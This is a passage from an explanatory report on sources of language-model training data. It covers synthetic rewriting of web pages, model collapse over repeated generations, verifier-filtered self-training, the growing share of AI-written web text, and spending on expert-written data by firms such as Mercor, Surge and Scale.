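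At every model size, the best mixture had a lower loss than the best run on the seed alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. At the largest budget, its loss was about 1.17 with 71% rewrites and 1.51 with none. Much of that difference is damage from memorizing the seed, which a developer could avoid by stopping training early. The run without rewrites reached 1.24 at its best point during training, so rewrites still lowered the loss by about 0.08.

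Rewrites helped with maths and code at every budget, but not always with answering questions. The 3-billion-parameter model answered questions better without rewrites until the budget exceeded six passes, and the smallest model did so at every budget except one.

The comparison may also favour rewriting somewhat. The researchers tuned their training settings on a small model trained on fresh text, not on models trained repeatedly on the same pages. Stronger weight decay can make repetition less harmful, so training on the seed alone with better settings might have narrowed the gap.

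The rewriters had a little outside help, because a model trained only on web pages doesn't reliably follow instructions. The researchers gave each rewriter 4,000 example rewrites of 1,000 seed pages, written by GLM-5.2, a strong model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The examples came to 7 million tokens, or 0.14% of the seed. GLM-5.2 and another strong model also helped choose which version of each rewriter to use. This help was enough to teach a format but probably not much knowledge. The rewriters were still mediocre. None beat SmolLM2 in more than 39% of the judges' comparisons, and the published samples include wrong arithmetic and invented details.

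In one variation that relied more on outside teaching, the researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter rewriter with the longer procedure that SmolLM2's developers had used to teach that model to follow instructions. Models trained on the new rewrites had lower loss in all 15 comparisons, by 0.046 on average. But 80% of the reduction came from two collections, one of them code, and loss rose on half of the 16 collections. The gain seems to come more from imported knowledge of code than from better rewriting in general. The main result used only 7 million outside tokens, so it is better evidence that a model can gain from rewrites without a stronger teacher.

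### Keeping a page's rewrites together

Developers may be able to get more from the same page by changing how they arrange its rewrites. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 300 million parameters only 200 million tokens of DCLM text but as much compute as it could use. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrote each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. The researchers tuned the weight decay, the share of synthetic text and the number of passes. They measured loss on new DCLM pages, so the rewrites couldn't lower it just by looking more like the test text.

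The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41. Kim and colleagues estimate that without rewrites the model would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss. They call this ratio data efficiency, and it measures savings in text, not compute. The 32 rewrites of every page totaled about 3.7 billion tokens and improved the model as much as about 96 million additional real tokens would have.

Ordinary training shuffles these rewrites among all the other documents. A megadoc instead joins everything made from one page into a single long document. One kind puts all the rewrites before the original page, and it raised data efficiency to 1.64. Another kind keeps the page in its original order but inserts short explanations of how each passage leads to the next, and it raised data efficiency to 1.80.

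The advantage of megadocs over shuffled rewrites grew from 0.02 in loss with 4 rewrites per page to 0.07 with 32. Kim and colleagues attribute this growth to longer training, because the models could take about five times as many training steps before overfitting. When the researchers used the settings that suited shuffled rewrites, megadocs still helped, but their advantage stopped growing.

Llama 3.1 8B is a much stronger model than the one in training, so these gains could be partly distillation. The researchers note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from the same synthetic text than the smaller model did, although it was closer to Llama in ability, which is a reason to doubt that distillation explains all of the gains. They also cite a more direct test, in which Llama 3.1 8B trained on 1.3 million tokens of articles and then answered questions about them. Training repeatedly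 on the articles improved its accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites improved it by 16.6%. No stronger model was involved in this test, but Llama had already learned a great deal in its original training, and the task was to learn the contents of a few articles.

### Learning from related documents

A model can also learn to write new documents without examples from a stronger model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, searched a corpus for pairs of similar documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. They further trained a model already trained on the corpus to write one document of a pair when given the other. They then gave this model documents from the corpus and collected what it wrote.

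The results are looser than ordinary rewrites. For example, the model turned a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego into an essay about espresso machines and an article praising one of the cafés. This freedom also leads to factual errors. In a small run, about 15% of the synthetic documents contained them, compared with 2% of real ones. In a larger run with more seed text, the rate was about 9%.

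Yang and colleagues compared synthetic text with both repetition and fresh text, using a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training text | Accuracy, 200 billion training tokens | Accuracy, 1 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Seed text, repeated 20 times | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Seed text and synthetic documents | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Much more fresh text | 53.2% | 57.1% |

The two runs used seeds of 10 billion and 50 billion tokens. In the smaller run, synthetic documents brought 42% of the accuracy gain that came from 20 times as much fresh text. In the larger run they brought 48%, but the researchers had only enough fresh text for about 10 times the seed, and the whole gain was less than two percentage points. The results were less encouraging for loss on ordinary web text, where synthetic documents brought about half of the possible improvement in the smaller run and only a sixth in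 the larger one.

These comparisons use equal numbers of training tokens but don't count the compute for producing the synthetic text. By the rule for estimating compute, using a model of the same size to generate 75 billion of the 200 billion tokens adds about 25% to the compute. A developer also has to train the first model, which generates the text.

### Does rewriting stop helping at 7 billion parameters?

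In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin and colleagues project that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on natural text plus up to 16 SmolLM2 rewrites of each document. They then fitted a formula, similar to the one they used for repetition, that converts the rewrites into an equivalent amount of fresh text, up to a ceiling. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted ceiling is about 0.7 times the original corpus for a model with 600 million parameters. For a model with 7 billion, the projected ceiling is 0.03 times the corpus, so unlimited paraphrasing would be worth at most 3% more fresh text.

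Roberts and colleagues respond that their 22-billion-parameter model clearly did better with rewrites. Much of this conflict comes from the choice of test. Qin and colleagues measured loss on new documents from their training corpus, while Paloma includes a lot of text unlike FineWeb-Edu. The formula for E(R) comes from an argument in which natural text alone gives the lowest possible loss when the test text comes from the same source. On the collections most like its training pages, the 22-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from rewrites, as the forecast would suggest.

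The forecast's formula also doesn't allow a rewritten token to be worth more than a fresh one. Yet replacing fresh pages with rewrites lowered the Paloma loss of the 22-billion-parameter models, which trained on the same number of tokens either way.

The 7-billion threshold depends on how much fresh text the model has. In the fitted formula, the ceiling is proportional to

(D/N)^(−1.52) × N^(−1.30) = D^(−1.52) × N^(0.22),

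where D now counts only fresh tokens. If the corpus stays the same size, a larger model gains slightly more from paraphrases, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result for their larger model. Paraphrasing stops helping in the forecast because the corpus grows along with the model. Taken literally, the formula implies that it would be nearly worthless for any developer with trillions of good tokens. But no model in the study read more than 30 billion fresh tokens, so this is a very long extrapolation.

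The results do conflict for small seeds. With 3 billion parameters and 5 billion fresh tokens, the fitted ceilings are about 6 times the corpus for repetition and 4 times for paraphrasing, so repetition should eventually work better. Roberts and colleagues found the opposite. Differences in method could explain this, since Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay and never combined rewrites with repeated pages. The megadocs experiments are the fairest comparison because their settings were tuned both with and without rewrites, and they were tested on new pages from the same corpus. Rewriting worked better in those experiments, but they used a strong outside rewriter.

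### Where the gain could come from

It may seem impossible for a model to learn more from text that another model made from the same seed. Information theory has a precise version of this objection, called the data processing inequality. Let X be the facts about the world, Y the seed text and Z the rewrites. If the rewriter knows about X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The rewrites can't reveal more about the world than the seed does.

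But this limits only what an ideal learner could find in the text. Real models miss much of what is there, just as a student who knows the axioms may miss theorems that follow from them. A model could improve by spending more compute on the same information, rewritten in a form that is easier to learn from.

Part of the gain probably comes from rewrites making the seed harder to memorize. This would explain why the best share of rewrites rose as the models made more passes through the seed, and why megadocs allowed longer training. Developers of image models get a similar benefit from adding blurred copies of their training pictures, even though the copies contain nothing new.

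Rewriting may also bring out connections that ordinary training misses. Yang and colleagues suppose that similar documents share an underlying concept c. To write document d₂ from document d₁, a model has to work out the concept first, so the probability is

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁),

where the sum runs over possible concepts. Ordinary training treats each document separately and never asks for this step. Synthetic documents then pass on what the model learned from it. This is a plausible account, but the experiments show only that the method works, not that this is the reason.

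A third possibility is that training on model-written text has the same effect as averaging several models. Kim and colleagues tested this with text that a model wrote freely rather than by rewriting a page. Training on this text improved a single model, but a large group of such models had an estimated loss of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 for a group trained on real text alone. Rewrites lowered a group's loss by at least 0.12. Averaging therefore doesn't explain the benefit of rewrites, though Llama's outside knowledge might explain some of it.

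If rewriting helps by using the seed text more fully, the seed text still limits the gain. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that a fixed pool of text limits both how many training passes are useful and how large a model is useful. Rewriting seems to raise these limits, but no experiment shows that it removes them. The gain would then be one-off for each corpus, and a developer would need new text or another source of information to go further.

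### One round of improvement

None of these experiments used the improved model as the next rewriter. Roberts and colleagues produced all the rewrites before training the final model, and Yang and colleagues report one round of synthesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same method for pretraining, and there too the model produces one synthetic corpus at the end. A recurring gain would require the new model to write better training text than the old one did, and the next model to benefit from it.

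One control experiment provides limited evidence about a second round. Roberts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on rewrites from a 3-billion-parameter rewriter instead of one its own size. With the best mixture at each budget, the larger rewriter closed between −4% and 22% of the gap in loss between the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models. The negative figure means that it sometimes made the loss slightly worse. The larger rewriter had a much bigger advantage when the training text was all rewrites, but that worked less well than the best mixture.

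A second round would therefore probably add less than the first, unless the model could barely rewrite at the start. The tests with Llama models that Kim and colleagues cite fit the earlier comparisons of rewriter size. Rewrites from a 1-billion-parameter model were useless or harmful, those from an 8-billion-parameter model helped a lot, and those from a 70-billion-parameter model were hardly better than the 8-billion-parameter model's. Frontier models rewrite ordinary web pages well enough, but perhaps not difficult mathematics or research.

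Growing compute could still make this single improvement look like several. In the experiments with a 5-billion-token seed, more training on the seed alone soon stopped helping, while more training on the best mixtures continued to help. If a developer's compute grows faster than its supply of text, the advantage of rewriting text over repeating it would widen for a while, even with the same rewriter and prompts.

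## Training each generation on the last one's output

Model collapse is the best-known reason to doubt that models can keep improving over many rounds of training on model-written text. It is a gradual loss of quality and variety in a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output. The idea dates from 2023, and *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought it to a wide audience.

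### How rare cases drop out

Suppose 1% of the documents in a corpus mention some unusual disease. A model learns this share exactly and generates 100 new documents to train the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, the disease is gone from the training data and can't return later in the loop. If two documents mention it, the next model will mention it twice as often. The share drifts up and down until it reaches zero or 100%. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this simple setting, the loop must end with a single outcome repeated forever. They also show that the chance of any given outcome being the one that remains equals its original share, so the disease disappears from 99 loops in 100.

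The spread of a quantity shrinks in a similar way. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which is the value that makes the observed numbers most probable, is

s² = (1/n) × Σ(x_i − x̄)²,

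where x̄ is the average of the n numbers. On average this estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 0.99 a round.

| Rounds | Expected variance | Variance in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

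The variance of a typical run shrinks faster than the average because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, but a typical run still loses about 1% of its variance each round. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original, so random errors that cancel on average still shrink the result when they multiply. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance tends to zero even with the corrected estimate.

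Larger samples slow this down a lot. With a million numbers per round, the expected variance falls by only one part in a million each round. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so sampling error is unlikely to distort common patterns much. But a fact that appears in only three documents has about a 5% chance of being left out of a new corpus of the same size, however large the corpus is. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), words that occurred more often in the original corpus take more rounds to disappear.

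Real models also make errors that larger samples don't remove. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to numbers with two peaks, or its training may be imperfect. Developers also often deliberately cut out rare text by setting models to favour likely words. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) links this kind of truncation to the loss of some skills and to a breakdown of the usual scaling laws, so that more data no longer brings the expected improvement.

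### Replacing real text or adding to it

To test the effect on language models, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on them from 115 to 34. The model then generated a continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, and these continuations formed a dataset of the same size for training the next model.

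The researchers report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when they kept none of the original articles. Even if perplexity rose by 28 points, the models were still far better than before they had trained on any of the articles. The decline was minor when the researchers mixed in 10% of the original articles at every generation. The samples look worse than the scores, however. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

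Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old text doesn't vanish from the web when new text appears. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so even the original data was synthetic. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to help train the next model. The loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Replacing the stories with ever larger synthetic collections still made the models worse, though more slowly, so both the original stories and the amount of text mattered.

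The mathematics is simplest for a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. If E₁ is the error of the first model, trained only on real data, the error after n generations is

replacing: E₁ × n

adding: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

Each generation adds new noise. When data accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the pool, so it adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/n². The sum of the 1/n² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the synthetic data grow but the original data are no longer included, the terms are roughly 1/n, and the error rises slowly without limit.

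| Generation | Error when replacing | Error when replacing with a growing synthetic set | Error when adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, and adding each generation's output to the existing data meets that standard. But in this model the second generation's error is 25% higher than the first's, and no later generation gets back to the first's level. By the tenth generation the pool is ten times as large, and if all of it were real data, the error would be about 0.1 times the first generation's instead of 1.55 times. The language models did sometimes improve when stories accumulated, but the later ones also trained for more steps, which could explain the improvement.

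Much of the dispute since then depends on which comparison a researcher chooses. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the linear model collapses even when data accumulate. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) also ask whether more data keeps helping, and prove, for another simple kind of model, that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the result. The error can still be bounded, since a model can stop improving without getting worse.

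Other work has looked for the conditions that keep a loop stable. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates a maximum amount of synthetic data below which a mixture can avoid collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that the sample must grow every round, and faster than linearly if the estimates are unbiased. That fits the middle column of the table, where linear growth isn't quite enough. Even adding synthetic data to the real data is safe only under certain mathematical conditions, according to the summary of recent results in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026).

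*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) puts more weight on fresh real data in every round. Storing the old data costs a developer almost nothing, but this remedy is much more expensive because every round still needs the new human text that synthetic text was supposed to replace.

Kang and colleagues ran large single-round experiments whose results suggest that the kind of synthetic text also matters. They found no degradation from training on rewritten web pages at foreseeable scales, but mixtures that included textbook-style articles written from scratch showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. This is probably because each rewrite starts from a real page, which limits how far it can drift.

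### Machine-written text on the web

A version of this loop already exists on the public web, because people publish model-written text and later crawls collect it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for errors by AI detectors, it estimates that about 24% of pages now contain text that a model wrote or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

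In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing in only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the same detector, although Visokay and colleagues added a second one for English. Looking only at English pages doesn't explain the lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Part of the gap may come from Visokay and colleagues' correction for AI text that the detectors miss, or from their exclusion of very short pages, but the exact share is unknown.

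Both figures include old pages. Bestvater and colleagues put the share at over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The firm Graphite, which counted only articles, found that AI-written ones briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and then stayed about level with them, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Axios also cites a 2022 estimate from Europol, the European police agency, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, which now looks far too high.

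Developers can choose pages that are less likely than average to contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, those that other important sites link to most, contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. Old crawls also remain available, such as the pre-2023 pages used to build DCLM-Baseline. The web as a whole therefore looks more like the case where synthetic text is added to real text than the case where it replaces real text. But developers who want pages about recent events have to accept a mixture of human and AI text or rely on a detector.

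There is little direct evidence on whether AI text in web data harms pretraining, and it conflicts. Hugging Face reports no degradation from the AI text that occurs naturally in FineWeb. Barbaro et al. report that a model trained on FineWeb did better after they removed the text that a commercial detector had flagged as AI-generated, even though this left less to train on. The detector may also have flagged spam and other poor writing, in which case part of the gain came from ordinary filtering. Hugging Face ran its test in 2024, when the share of AI text was less than half of today's by Visokay et al.'s estimates, so its result may be out of date.

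AI-generated text on the web also differs from the output of a closed loop because somebody asked for each piece, and often read it, corrected it or threw away a worse version before publishing. This weak form of checking may make the text less harmful to train on than the laboratory experiments suggest.

### How checking adds information

The limit set by the data processing inequality applies only if the loop gets all its information about the world from the seed text. A verifier can add information because its verdict can depend on the world directly, as when a test suite runs the program or a teacher knows the answer. Each yes-or-no verdict adds at most one bit, but a loop can collect millions of verdicts.

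Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much there is to gain from selecting among a model's answers. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its answers were correct to within 1% on 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time. But the model couldn't reliably pick out a correct answer, as the candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time.

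They also worked out how good a verifier has to be. Suppose a share p of the generated answers is wrong, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. The share of accepted answers that are right is

(1 − p)φ / [(1 − p)φ + pψ].

This is above one half as long as p is below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

For a simple task with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that a model trained on the answers a verifier accepts becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below a threshold, and always wrong if it is above. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50%. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%, so a generator that is wrong 70% of the time could still train a perfect successor, because the remaining mistakes average out. Real tasks have many possible answers and limited data, and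 the shift from success to failure is much less abrupt.

In the eigenvalue task, a model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator, even though it had 50 times as much training data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model matched the generator when p* was about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts every right answer and about 54% of wrong ones. So a fairly poor verifier was enough to prevent decline, and any better one led to improvement, at least for one round.

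### Many rounds with an imperfect verifier

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens over many rounds when the verifier has errors of its own. In their linear model, θ* is the true set of weights and θ_c is the verifier's idea of them. The verifier accepts examples that are roughly consistent with θ_c. Selection reduces the random error in the model's weights but also pulls them towards θ_c. After k rounds, the model's weights θ_k satisfy

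E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) × E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise,

where E means the average over possible runs and ρ is less than 1. The noise fades if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, so the model ends up at θ_c, and its final squared error is the verifier's own, ‖θ* − θ_c‖². If the first model has a squared error of 100 and the verifier has one of 9, the loop can improve from 100 to 9 and then stop. If the verifier's squared error is 144, the loop ends up worse than it started. A stricter verifier speeds up the approach but doesn't change the end point. With no verifier at all, growing samples can keep the error bounded, but nothing pulls the model towards the truth.

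Their experiments followed this pattern. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and a verifier on up to 60,000, then retrained the generator for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that the verifier rated best. With the strongest verifier, the images improved quickly and then levelled off at 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 digits scored 17.6. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. In a 15-round test on news summaries, scores rose at first and then levelled off, while scores without filtering stayed near their starting point.

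Gains from a fixed, imperfect verifier therefore seem to have a ceiling. In both experiments, the verifier also drew on real data that the generator had not trained on (60,000 digits in one and human-written summaries in the other), so the loop mostly passed on existing knowledge. This resembles distillation more than discovery, though it is useful to someone who can consult a verifier but can't obtain its data.

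An exact check has no such ceiling because it makes no errors. A proof checker can confirm a new proof, which is why reinforcement learning with verifiers is the more promising case for recurring gains. But a verifier can only select from what the generator produces. When Feng and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 1% to 0.5%, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 50 candidates fell from 60.4% to 22.9%. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a developer needs about a million attempts to get one good example.

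### Work without a reliable check

Most writing, such as essays, business plans and research proposals, has no exact check, so people or other models have to judge it. A model that writes better does not always judge better. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 summarize news articles and used Llama 3, which writes better ones, to choose which summaries to train on. This worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama 2's own selections worked better, and the model trained on them beat the original. But the researchers attribute that gain to extra news articles in the selected data, which the original model had not trained on, so it came from new human text as well as the model's own judgement.

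They recommend measuring p* before training to find out whether a judge is good enough. That helps with summaries because people have written reference versions to compare against. Research proposals may have no agreed right answers from which to estimate φ and ψ. Without them, a developer would struggle to tell whether the judge's bias is small enough for the loop to improve.

Repeated selection by a judge can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which models retrained on people's preferred outputs converge on whatever scores highest and lose diversity. A developer who watched only the judge's scores would miss this loss, because the scores would keep rising as rare cases disappeared. Better judges could allow further gains, but in subjects without exact checks, much of the knowledge they need currently comes from human experts.

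## Buying data from human experts

Paid expert work is a renewable source of training data because, unlike the supply of old web pages, it can continue for as long as somebody pays for it. Its limit is cost, meaning how much data a given sum buys and whether the next billion dollars improves models as much as the last.

### From a lawyer's desk to a training run

The simplest product is a worked solution for a model to imitate, such as a doctor's written reasoning from symptoms to diagnosis. Buyers also pay experts to grade a model's answers, or to write a rubric (a list of criteria) that another model uses to grade them. For office work, they buy recordings of a professional completing a realistic task step by step. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of slide decks, for which a seller might hire management consultants and designers to define what makes a good one.

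Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires specialists to produce such data, has published enough to trace one kind of item from start to finish. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes a task about an S corporation, a type of American company that has to pay its shareholders in proportion to their holdings. A lawyer must decide whether the company's payouts followed tax law. The files include shareholder agreements, a schedule of payouts and the relevant law. One shareholder received too much in 2022 and 2024, which a reader notices only by comparing the payouts with the holdings.

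To make a task like this, an expert assembles the files and writes the request and the rubric. The rubric might give credit for concluding that the company broke the rules, naming the overpaid shareholder and citing the right section of the tax code.

In Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), the delivered files form a package that a computer can run as a small isolated workplace, with programs for documents, email and chat. The model attempts the task 16 times. A language model grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to work as it did in the better ones. The expert has finished before any of this starts, and the developer can reuse the task for a later model.

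Foody and colleagues compared an open model's work on the S corporation task before and after training on 874 tasks of this kind. The original model assumed the payouts matched the holdings and wrote a polished memo that wrongly cleared the company. The trained model looked up the tax code, ran short programs to check the sums and found the overpayments.

### How much developers spend

Reports about these companies mix several measures of revenue. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money the companies pass on to the experts. A run rate is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so at a fast-growing company it can be far higher than the past year's revenue.

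Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financing papers described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. This was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91% came from AI model developers, and Mercor's largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

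*The AI “Data Factory” Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors and that its annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June. That is about $167 million for the month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive announced that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

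Gross revenue is the best measure of what developers spend on data, because the price of the data includes the experts' pay. It slightly overestimates that spending, since Mercor also sells tests of finished models. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reports Mercor's claim that its rivals Surge AI and Scale AI count revenue the same way.

Figures for the other sellers are less complete. Vinn and Hu (2025), of Reuters, give 2024 revenue for Surge and Scale. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives the only 2025 figure for Surge but cites no source for it. Inc. Russia repeats TechCrunch's figures for Handshake and Micro1, and Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* covers Snorkel.

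| Seller | Amount | Period | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | over $1 billion | 2024 | Revenue |
| Scale | $870 million | 2024 | Revenue |
| Surge | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Revenue, weakly sourced |
| Mercor | $2 billion | June 2026 | Gross run rate |
| Handshake | over $1 billion | 2026 | Gross run rate |
| Micro1 | $500 million | 2026 | Gross run rate |
| Snorkel | $350 million | September 2026 | Run rate |

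Some of these companies have grown very fast. Snorkel's run rate was about $20 million a year earlier, and Micro1's was $100 million eight months earlier. But part of this growth came from customers switching sellers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Mercor's run rate rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million in September, and suggests that some of its new customers left Scale after Meta bought 49% of it.

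Sellers' combined revenue gives a rough idea of how fast the whole market is growing. Surge and Scale together had about $1.9 billion of revenue in 2024. The 2026 figures plus Surge's for 2025 total about $5.3 billion. That is 2.8 times as much after roughly two years, or growth of about 1.7-fold a year. The estimate leaves out Scale's current revenue, several smaller sellers and whatever developers spend on experts they hire themselves, so the true rate could be quite different.

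Spending on computing power seems to be growing at least as fast. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) cites a Rhodium Group estimate that 13 Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, 103% more than in 2025. Rhodium puts this at 15–20% of the American level, which implies $700 billion to $930 billion in the United States. Known spending on expert data is less than 1% of that, although much of the infrastructure is used to serve customers rather than for training.

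Beren Millidge thinks it plausible that spending on human data is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says he lacks the data to claim it. Inc. Russia mentions researchers who think spending on data could eventually equal spending on compute. If data spending grew 3.5-fold a year and infrastructure spending doubled each year, a 150-fold gap between them would close in about nine years. If data spending grew only 1.7-fold a year, the gap would widen.

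Mercor expects slower growth. Its run rate had doubled in four months by the summer, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, but the company forecast a rise of 40% in six months, to a run rate of $2.8 billion at the end of the year. It also told investors that model developers would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as other businesses buy more.

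### What Chinese laboratories buy

The usual estimate is that China's six largest AI laboratories together spend $500 million a year on data from American labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces this figure to two entrepreneurs, who told Forbes that they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all types of data, and nobody has published a breakdown. Mercor earned only 2% of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026, according to ChinaTalk. However, Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year to win more customers, including Chinese developers.

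The Chinese laboratories buy some of the same datasets that American ones have already bought. Once a seller has made a dataset, another copy costs almost nothing, and Inc. Russia puts the gross margin on resold data at 80–90%. Buying these copies helps Chinese developers catch up but doesn't advance the frontier.

ChinaTalk also reports that American laboratories may pay up to four or five times more for exclusive data. If so, most of what they pay for an exclusive dataset is for keeping it from competitors. Such a dataset could be worth a lot to its buyer even if it improved the model only slightly, as long as rivals didn't get the same improvement.

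### What a billion dollars buys

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion and the seller passes two thirds of it to experts, as Mercor does. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge's work platform pays around $30 an hour. Doctors and lawyers cost more, so the table also includes assumed rates of $100 and $200. Suppose also that an expert produces 500 words of finished text an hour, or about 670 tokens. The table compares the total number of tokens with DCLM-Baseline, the filtered web corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens.

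| | $30 an hour | $100 an hour | $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | 22 million | 6.7 million | 3.3 million |
| Tokens | 15 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Share of DCLM-Baseline | 0.4% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| Cost of matching DCLM-Baseline | $260 billion | $860 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Expert-written text would barely improve a model if it were used only to increase the amount of training data. In the scaling law L = E + B/D^β, where L is loss and D is the number of training tokens, more data shrinks only the term B/D^β. If β is 0.3, adding 0.4% more tokens shrinks that term by about 0.1%. A developer could get the same effect for almost nothing by slightly loosening its web filter.

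Expert data is therefore worth its price only if it supplies something the corpus lacks. Confidential legal and financial work, for example, rarely appears on the web. If a corpus held only 20 million tokens of carefully reasoned tax memos, spending $10 million on experts at $100 an hour would add another 44 million, more than tripling the supply.

An expert's work yields much more training data when it goes into a rubric, because a rubric can grade any number of attempts. Mercor's September training run used 1,928 tasks. If the request and rubric together took 1,000 tokens per task, the experts wrote about 2 million tokens, not counting the company files. One pass with 16 attempts per task produces about 31,000 attempts, which ranged in length from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. If they averaged 30,000, the model would learn from more than 900 million tokens of its own work, or about 480 for every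 token in the requests and rubrics.

### What the sellers have measured

The spending suggests that expert data has some effect, as Byrnes argues, but it doesn't show how large that effect is. Buyers can also be wrong, especially when they are racing each other and can't wait to see what worked. Few direct measurements are public, and most of those come from the sellers.

Mercor has published three tests, all using APEX-Agents, its own benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. None of those tasks appears in the training data.

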